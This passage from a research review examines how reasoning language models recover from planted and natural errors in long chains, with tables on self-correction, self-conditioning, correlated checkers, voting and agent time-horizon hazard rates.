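In a further test on the logic puzzles, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with one paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each. They scored every attempt individually because the majority measure makes recovery look more reliable than it is. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still reached the right answer in 99.1% of attempts after five wrong steps. If each error had the same independent chance of ruining an attempt, the models recovered from about 99.8% of the errors, since 0.998⁵ is about 0.99.

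That calculation works for the largest models but not for the small ones. The third column below shows the value predicted from each model's accuracy after one wrong step, assuming independence.

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | Predicted after five | Observed after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
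| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 74.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 10.2% | 45.6% |

The small models did much better than predicted, probably because they fail the same few puzzles each time. A puzzle that a model would have failed anyway is already counted as a failure after the first wrong step, so later errors can't lower the score any further on that puzzle. Between one wrong step and five, the smallest model lost about 8% of the attempts that had still been succeeding with each extra error, far less than its score of 63.4% after one wrong step suggests.

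Even the largest models can survive an error without catching it, either because the wrong step never affects the answer or because the model guesses correctly, which is easy on the two kinds of puzzle that have only two possible answers. Some of the planted steps may also be correct. In the paper's own example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the original equal to nine times the original minus 12, which is right. Another language model wrote the steps and was told to make them plausible but wrong. If many of them are correct, recovery was easier than it looks.

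### Doubt and rewording

The models usually expressed doubt about the planted text right away. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. In undisturbed chains, 15% of sentences did. The share jumped after noise or misleading text, rose less after a harmless step, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Chains that ended in the right answer contained slightly more doubt than those that didn't.

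By contrast, when another model reworded the chain so far, the share of doubtful sentences fell to about 7% in the reworded part and stayed near 8% after the original model took over. Rewording also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to be harmless. It shortened the chains of seven models by 22% to 62% and more than tripled the length of the other two models' chains.

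The researchers conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery. The rewording result is consistent with this, but rewording changes more than the amount of doubt. A language model judged 7% of the reworded maths chains and 8% of the logic chains not equivalent to the originals, so some of the lost accuracy may come from mistakes that the rewording introduced.

A more direct test was to append the word "Wait" after each change. On the logic puzzles, this raised majority robustness by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the position of the change, when the inserted text was about an unrelated topic. When the inserted text was a wrong step, the gain was less than one point. The larger models had little room to improve, but the result suggests that prompting a model to doubt its reasoning mainly helps when it has gone off topic. The result is weak evidence that models catch wrong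 steps by doubting them.

### The token cost of recovery

A model that reaches the right answer may generate many extra tokens to get there. The next table gives the average change in chain length from the original, excluding the planted text.

| Model | After a correct step from another model | After a wrong step | After a Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% |
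| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5% | +20% | +57% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +54% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +9% | +53% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404% | +390% | +625% |

Any interruption can lengthen a chain, so the fairest measure of how much an error lengthens it is the difference between the first two columns. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step added 3% to 18% of the original length more than a correct step did. The exception is Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose chains grew about fivefold even after a correct step, so repairing an error can't explain that growth.

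Recovery added little to the length of the reasoning. Starting again would have added about 50% on average, because the changes came, on average, halfway through the chain. Irrelevant text added far more length than a wrong step did, even though it contained nothing to repair. This matters for systems that insert search results or other outside text into a model's reasoning.

### Why other experiments find less recovery

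In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model finished the solution. DeepSeek-R1 mostly recovered, but the other six, including an early version of QwQ, lost much of their accuracy.

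Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tried to train recovery directly. They began some of the training solutions for Qwen3-4B with a flawed step, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. On 100 test problems that began with a flawed step, the trained model got 24% right, compared with 19% for a copy trained without flawed openings and 20% for the untrained model. The paper presents this as evidence that exposure to errors teaches recovery and that ordinary training makes models more fragile. But the drop after ordinary training is one problem out of 100, and each figure has a standard error of about four points.

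In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly written solutions to school maths problems and planted a different kind of flaw in each of five tests. A wrong calculation lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, but the loss ranged from 58 points for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral to none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The table compares accuracy with and without a planted error. The last column is accuracy with the error divided by accuracy without it. This ratio would equal the share of errors repaired if every unrepaired error led to a wrong answer and repaired attempts were correct as often as attempts with no planted error.

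| Experiment | Model | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with the error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues, school maths | Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 45% |
| Silver and colleagues, school maths | QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Silver and colleagues, school maths | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 93% |
| Amjith and colleagues, competition maths | Qwen3-4B, trained on flawed openings | 41% | 24% | 59% |
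| Aravindan and Kejriwal, school maths | Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal, school maths | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal, school maths | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | 101% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The low ratios are for small models or models that don't reason at length before answering, while R1 and recent commercial models recover nearly as well as the best open models did in the von Recum experiment. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that a tenfold increase in model size raises the ratio for wrong calculations by about 0.19. This estimate is rough because they had to guess the commercial models' sizes, and those models are also newer and trained differently.

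The position of the error probably matters too. An error in the first 100 tokens has little correct work before it that could expose the mistake. R1 lost seven points on school maths but only two on the harder MATH-500 problems, whose longer solutions may give a model more chances to detect the error.

Style explains another apparent conflict. When QwQ 32B Preview continued an opening written by another model, its accuracy on school maths was 24%, compared with 66% after its own openings. Silver and colleagues found that the unfamiliar style often failed to trigger the model's usual self-checking. But in the model-swap test, the later QwQ-32B continued another model's chains without trouble. Those chains came from reasoning models, so they probably contained the kind of self-questioning that QwQ-32B writes. von Recum and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which reasoning models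 struggled to recover from a misleading opening, but they consider it closer to an attack through the prompt because the opening did not come from the model's own reasoning.

The low scores in the training experiment may be partly due to the token limit. During training, Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, too few to both check its work and finish it. Kang and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-8B needs about 2,500 tokens on average to reach even its first answer on MATH-500.

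The type of flaw made a large difference in the tests by Aravindan and Kejriwal. Changing the units in a solution lowered scores by nine points on average, a false claim attributed to whoever wrote the problem lowered them by three, and missing steps by two. Irrelevant details had almost no effect. The result for units is doubtful, because the altered solutions were mathematically correct and many of the questions didn't specify a unit. A model that answered 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes could count as wrong.

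### The same error in a user's message and in a model's reply

In these tests, the error was sometimes in the model's own text and sometimes in text supplied by someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared the two cases directly. One model ended its turn without a correction when its reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" already read "The answer is 3", but it pointed out the error and gave the right answer when the same sentence was in the user's message.

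Tsui calls this difference the blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models that don't reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but often failed to use it on their own text. However, when the error is in a user's message, the model also gets a new turn in which to respond, and Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of who made the error.

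Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The table compares the blind spots of two Llama models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 with those of comparable Llama models without that training. The first test uses trivial questions, the second uses school maths with planted errors, and the third uses real errors from model-written solutions to harder problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in own reply | Blind spot | Blind spot without reasoning training |
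|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, trivial questions | 90.6% | 46.2% | 49% | 83% |
| 8B, school maths | 69.2% | 59.9% | 13% | 97% |
| 8B, real errors | 49.1% | 48.9% | 0.5% | 89% |
| 70B, trivial questions | 95.8% | 85.0% | 11% | 46% |
| 70B, school maths | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% | 69% |
| 70B, real errors | 62.5% | 65.6% | −5% | 32% |

A model can have a small blind spot and still fail to repair most errors. On real errors, the 8-billion-parameter model has almost no blind spot, but it reaches the right answer less than half the time and does equally badly wherever the error appears.

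Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In typical datasets for fine-tuning chat models, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning-model output, the medians are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths.

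Models can correct these errors without extra training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off went from 12% accuracy to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with reasoning switched on. The model could already repair these errors and needed only a prompt to recheck its work. But every reply in this test contained an error, so a recheck could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The FlipFlop experiment described earlier showed how much accuracy models can lose when right answers are challenged too.

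Tsui looked for the mechanism in two models by comparing their internal activity when the error was in the user's message with their activity when it was in their own reply. Artificially shifting the second pattern towards the first made the models correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" produced hardly any of the same shift, so it seems to trigger correction through a different mechanism.

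### Errors that models make unaided

Nobody knows in advance where a natural error will occur, so Kang and colleagues tracked answers instead of steps. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and had a language model mark every line that stated a possible answer. People who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. The team counted any text between one stated answer and the next as a reflection.

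More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Most reflections follow an answer that is already right, so the 2% is not the share of errors that models correct. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that end up right. A minimum for this share can be calculated from the accuracy of first and final answers, shown here as averages over the five problem sets.

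| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, at least | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

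For all eight models, the minimum is between 7% and 19%. The true shares are somewhat higher, because some correct first answers became wrong and offset part of the gain.

Kang and colleagues consider the gain from reflection small for the number of tokens it uses. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens and lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. But its error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the extra checking had removed about a fifth of its errors. Whether that is worth the tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. The models also did more checking on easier problems, where it was less needed. Magistral stated an answer about nine times per chain on MATH-500, where 94% of its first answers were right, and only about four times on the much harder AIME problems.

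The same researchers examined two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from later reflection grew by at most 0.3 points. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first answer. That may be right, but first-answer accuracy includes the effect of any corrections the model makes before it first states an answer, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests. Here, the reasoning before that point usually runs to thousands of tokens. The study therefore shows that models seldom overturn a finished answer, but it doesn't measure how often they backtrack successfully before reaching one.

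Kang et al. also found that fine-tuning on chains that corrected a wrong answer was no better than fine-tuning on chains that only confirmed a right one. In both cases, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%. This seems to conflict with the success of the 5,306 reasoning examples in Tsui's experiment, but both of Kang's training sets consisted of reasoning-model output, which can contain plenty of corrections before the first answer. Tsui also tested planted slips, which a model may be able to fix with only a habit of checking, while Kang tested wrong answers that the model had reached by itself, which may require an idea it doesn't have.

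Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which shows that they could have fixed those errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, or may have simply missed them again.

### From recovery rates to a catch rate

The half-life of a long chain depends heavily on which of these figures is used. At an error rate of 1% per step and with no false revisions, a catch rate of 99.8% would give a half-life of about 35,000 steps. A catch rate between 7% and 19% would give about 75 to 85 steps, only slightly more than the 69 steps of a chain without repair.

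The higher figure almost certainly overstates how often models recover from their own errors. The planted-error experiment used only problems that every model had solved, which makes it easier to attribute a failure to the planted text but excludes the problems the models are most likely to get wrong. Unlike a planted error, a model's own mistake also often comes from a misunderstanding, which will probably persist when the model checks its work.

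Scoring only the final answer further raises the measured recovery rate, because harmless errors count as recoveries. Tsui reduced this problem in the school maths test by having a second model confirm that each planted error led to a wrong answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was tested in both experiments, was right 95% of the time after one wrong step in a logic puzzle, but only 60% of the time after an error in its own reply to a school maths problem. The tasks and token limits also differed, so the quality of the planted errors may not explain the whole gap.

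The range of 7% to 19% is probably too low because it covers only errors that survived until the model stated an answer, which are likely to be the hardest to notice. It also describes whole answers, whereas the half-life calculation needs a rate per step. The true catch rate for errors within a chain should lie between the two figures, but these experiments don't narrow it down much further.

The results on false revisions are more reassuring. After a correct step from another model, the larger reasoning models still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Adding "Wait" after such a step changed majority robustness on the logic puzzles by less than one point. Models like these may often question correct steps, but this seldom leads them to a wrong answer on problems they can solve.

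Almost all of this evidence comes from maths and logic, where a wrong step tends to contradict something else in the solution, while a mistaken assumption in, say, a business plan may not. The largest commercial models are also hard to test in this way, because most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, but had to supply the flawed solution as part of the task.

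Silver and colleagues suggest a better experiment for open-weight models. Researchers could look at the probabilities a model gives to possible continuations and plant a wrong one with a high probability. They would know where the error is, as with any planted error, but the model might well have made this one itself.

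## Whether one error makes the next more likely

In ordinary outputs, a step seems more likely to fail after a mistake than after a run of correct steps, whereas the independent-error model treats the two chances as equal. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that when 15% of the claims so far in a long answer are wrong, only about half of the later ones are right. The early errors may not cause the later ones, because a model that is weak on a subject will make mistakes throughout its answer even if none affects the others. To test whether one error leads to another, researchers have to change the earlier text while keeping the task the same.

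### A running sum with altered histories

Sinha and colleagues, who derived the horizon formula, ran this experiment on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned every word a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its value, add it to a running total and report the new total without reasoning first. One lookup and one addition count as one step.

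The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time, but the share of runs without any mistake fell quickly. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The first turn is easier than later ones because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a value. Still, the models were almost perfect at lookups alone and at adding two numbers alone, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining the two while keeping track of a total.

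The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, which they attribute to the longer context. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even though the turn number and the amount of text stayed the same. They call this second effect self-conditioning. They argue that it occurs because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors most likely continues with more errors.

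Larger models handled long contexts better than smaller ones, but not their own mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy, like that of smaller models, fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of failed agent runs and estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it misunderstood the task from the start, and the logs don't show whether this or the influence of earlier text caused the repetition.

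A later experiment suggests that the error rate can rise for one part of a task and stay level for another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row without reasoning. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for copying codes and adding stayed roughly level. But the rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

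Part of that rise came from harder steps, since a code can reappear after a gap of 300 records only late in a run. The model missed short-range repeats no more often in the second half than in the first. However, it also reported new codes as repeats more often, with 1 such error in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 after it.

Serval also showed that an error can persist without causing new ones. He added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier lines, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each later step added one correctly, so Sinha and colleagues' measure would score these steps as right, even though every count was wrong. When an outside program supplied the true count before each message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

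### When the model reasons before answering

Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning disappeared when they switched on Qwen3's reasoning mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so the models avoided the influence of their past errors without finding or repairing them.

A model that ignores its earlier totals in a running sum presumably has to add up the values again from the words in its context. This removes an old mistake without detecting it, but it works only when the model still has everything it needs to redo the sum. Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped non-reasoning models. Asking models to recheck the running total at each turn helped less. Gemma3 models gained at first but used up their context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely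 improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors as they checked.

Reasoning models perform worse when the task makes them read earlier errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 132 science questions and 653 number puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24.

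| Model | Science, no draft | Science, one wrong draft | Puzzles, no draft | Puzzles, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.2% | 35.7% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.0% | 16.9% | 78.3% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% | 43.4% |

Scores fell much less for stronger commercial models. On 13 competition problems, GPT-5 dropped from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. These drops could be due to chance because there were so few problems, and the same models showed no drop on some of the other problem sets.

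Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On the puzzles, their new solutions were still closer in structure to the draft than solutions written without it were. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b stayed low even in attempts where it had itself judged the draft to be wrong, although the Nemotron models largely recovered in such cases.

These losses are far larger than those in the planted-error experiments described earlier, which put one wrong paragraph into an otherwise correct chain on a problem the model had already solved. Cheng and colleagues supplied a complete wrong solution from one of the strongest open models in the test, and chose problems that those models sometimes got wrong. Their result is probably the better guide to how a model behaves after reasoning all the way to a wrong answer.

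They also trained gpt-oss-20b to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On ten competition problems, this raised its accuracy when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when given no draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

Reasoning lets models complete much longer chains within one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. The test scored only the final sum, so it doesn't show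 how many errors GPT-5 corrected along the way.

### What self-conditioning does to a long chain

Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run or explain why Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Something else must have raised the error rate before the first mistake, such as the growing context or the difficulty of keeping a running total.

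The damage comes when a model needs to recover from an error. The chain described earlier, which goes off track with a 1% chance per step and returns with a 10% chance, is on track 91% of the time. If the mistakes in its context cut the chance of returning to 1%, it is on track only 50% of the time. If unrepaired errors also become permanent at a rate of 1% per step, the same cut reduces the half-life from 826 steps to 181. These numbers are only illustrative, because Sinha and colleagues measured how often models made new errors, not how often they repaired old ones.

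Correcting an error may not end its effect either, because the false statement stays in the model's context. Cheng and colleagues found that a draft does harm even when the prompt labels it as wrong, which suggests that a retracted line of reasoning could still make later steps more likely to repeat the mistake. Deleting the failed attempt, or summarising it in a sentence, might then work better than correcting it in place.

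### Errors at a few decisive points

*Beyond Exponential Decay* departs from the independent-error model in a more optimistic direction. It proposes that most of the risk lies in a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while the other tokens become easier to predict as the context grows. If a text of n tokens contains k key tokens, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

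where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. The outcome depends on how quickly k grows with the length of the text. The table assumes an error rate of 1% for key tokens and zero for the rest.

| Number of key tokens | Success over 1,000 tokens | Success over 10,000 tokens | Success over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | effectively 0 |
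| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Ten more for each tenfold increase in length (30 at 1,000 tokens) | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Only the first row shows an exponential decline. The paper predicts one of the other patterns, reasoning that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. But it cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and a fixed share like that would produce the exponential decline in the first row.

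For the last row, the paper cites a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. That result is about how much text a model needs to read, which may differ from the number of decisions it has to get right as it writes. Also, a model isn't necessarily likely to get a token wrong just because the token depends on distant context.

At a constant error rate of one in 100,000, the remaining tokens alone would reduce the chance of success over 100,000 tokens to about 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* acknowledges that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so its decay curves are hypotheses rather than fits to data.

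There is better evidence that errors cluster on hard steps, as o4-mini's did in Pushkin and Abbé's checkers puzzle. But clustering helps a long chain only if hard steps also become rarer as the chain grows.

### Snowball errors

Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, argue that the error rate rises with every step. They distinguish the thought behind each step from the text the model writes for it, and define the snowball error as the total information about those thoughts that the text has so far failed to convey. They prove a lower bound on the chance of an error at each step, which depends on the average information loss over the earlier steps. If every step loses the same amount of information, the total loss grows, but the average and the lower bound stay constant. The bound rises only if later steps lose more than earlier ones.

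Nobody can observe the thoughts in this theory, so the experiment instead measured how much information the tokens of a response carried about the reference answer. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on school maths, the average information per token fell almost exponentially as responses got longer. But the experiment compared long responses with short ones, not late steps with early steps in the same response. Longer responses could also have a lower average because models tend to write more on harder problems, or because the same amount of information is spread over more tokens.

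Gan and colleagues then assume that if the previous step was correct, the chance of getting step l right is λe^(−l), capped at 100%, where λ is a constant. Suppose λ is just large enough to guarantee the first ten steps. The eleventh then succeeds 37% of the time and the fifteenth 0.7% of the time, so a 15-step solution succeeds about three times in ten million. Reasoning models regularly complete much longer chains. Gan and colleagues adopt the formula for convenience and state that their later results also hold under a looser assumption, so it is best read as an illustration.

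A snowball error in this sense is a first error that becomes more likely as the chain grows. Despite the name, it does not involve one mistake causing another, because the formula applies only while the previous step is correct. Unlike self-conditioning, this rising risk would lower the chance of a flawless run.

### Checkers that share the solver's mistakes

A checker's errors can also be linked to the solver's. A model that has learned a false rule will use it to solve a problem and then again to check the solution. More checks by the same model will catch slips but not errors that come from the false rule.

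Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 wrong answers and catches 70% of them on its first pass. The table shows how many survive repeated checks under three assumptions. In the second column, every error is equally easy to catch and each check is independent. The third column uses an example from *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), in which some errors are harder to catch than others and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. In the last column, the checker shares the misconception behind 100 of the errors and never catches them.

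| Number of checks | Independent checks | Some errors harder to catch | 100 errors never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 144 |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 110 |
| 5 | 2 | 49 | 100 |
| 10 | effectively 0 | 18 | 100 |

The difference does not show at the first check. In Han's example, the second check catches only 49% of the errors that reach it and the tenth catches 14%, because the remaining errors are ones the checker tends to accept. Han tested the theory only on simulated data. He cites Tsui's blind spot as evidence that real checkers miss many errors. However, that blind spot might disappear if the text were moved into a user's message, whereas a false belief would remain.

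Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide more direct evidence. They had models from several families judge their own and one another's answers on nine sets of problems, and calculated how much accuracy would rise if each solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. The calculated gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

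One explanation is a shared misconception. Another is that an accurate model makes most of its errors on hard problems, as with the repair rates discussed earlier. Lu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and only 1% to 2% of those from older models. If reasoning models do check their work first, the errors left for a second check are the ones the first check missed, as in Han's example.

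Using a different model doesn't remove the problem entirely. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. In that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would give 33%. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike.

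### The limit on voting

Voting needs no checker, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed up to 10,000 attempts per problem on school maths and 256 on competition maths. The models they studied are old, and none is a reasoning model.

| Model and test | Right on a single attempt | Right after voting | At least one attempt right |
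|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school maths | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, school maths | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, competition maths | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting was clearly more accurate than a single attempt, but adding more attempts eventually stopped helping. For the smallest model, accuracy barely changed after about 64 attempts. The last column overstates what a good checker could achieve, because some of the thousands of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer will be right by luck.

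The attempts were independent in that one did not influence the next, but they all came from the same model, so whatever made it prone to a particular wrong answer affected all of them. Using several models only partly reduces this problem. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine different models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Together, the nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

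## How success falls as agent tasks get longer

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or filling in forms. It usually gets more external feedback than a model working through a maths problem, because commands return errors and programs fail their tests. But an agent's mistakes can change things outside its text, and on a long task it may have to work from a summary of what it did earlier. Results from mathematics are therefore a poor guide to whether agents recover from mistakes well enough to finish long tasks.

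### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks ranged from one second to about 30 hours of human work, and the researchers timed skilled people on most of them. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

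Task length here means the number of minutes a skilled person would need, regardless of how many tokens or actions the agent uses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can run unattended for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems also do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel.

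METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The agent can run the code and react to the results, so its success rate already includes the benefit of correcting its own mistakes. The time horizon therefore depends on the mistakes left uncorrected rather than the total number the agent makes.

### A constant hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that this rate is roughly constant for METR's agents. In Ord (2025), *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the chance of completing a task of length t is

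P(success) = 0.5^(t/T),

where T is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the independent-error model with minutes of human work in place of steps, and T is the half-life.

Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks completes only a quarter of 16-hour tasks, because it must get through two eight-hour stretches in a row. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He judged that his curves fitted the agents' results about as well overall as METR's, but had not yet made a formal statistical comparison.

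Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He inferred that agents seemed not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That inference is weak because, in the one-chance model of repair described earlier, an agent that repaired nine errors in ten would still have a constant hazard, though a lower one than an agent that repaired none.

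### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, and Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes the result. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the constant-hazard formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Each doubling of length multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), so it falls by 24% if k is 0.6 and by 35% if k is 0.37.

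Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model, which convinced Ord. He gave little weight to the better fit, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the typical value of k at about 0.6 for agents, compared with about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks.

The table shows what the formula implies for the success rate on tasks shorter and longer than the 50% horizon.

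| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

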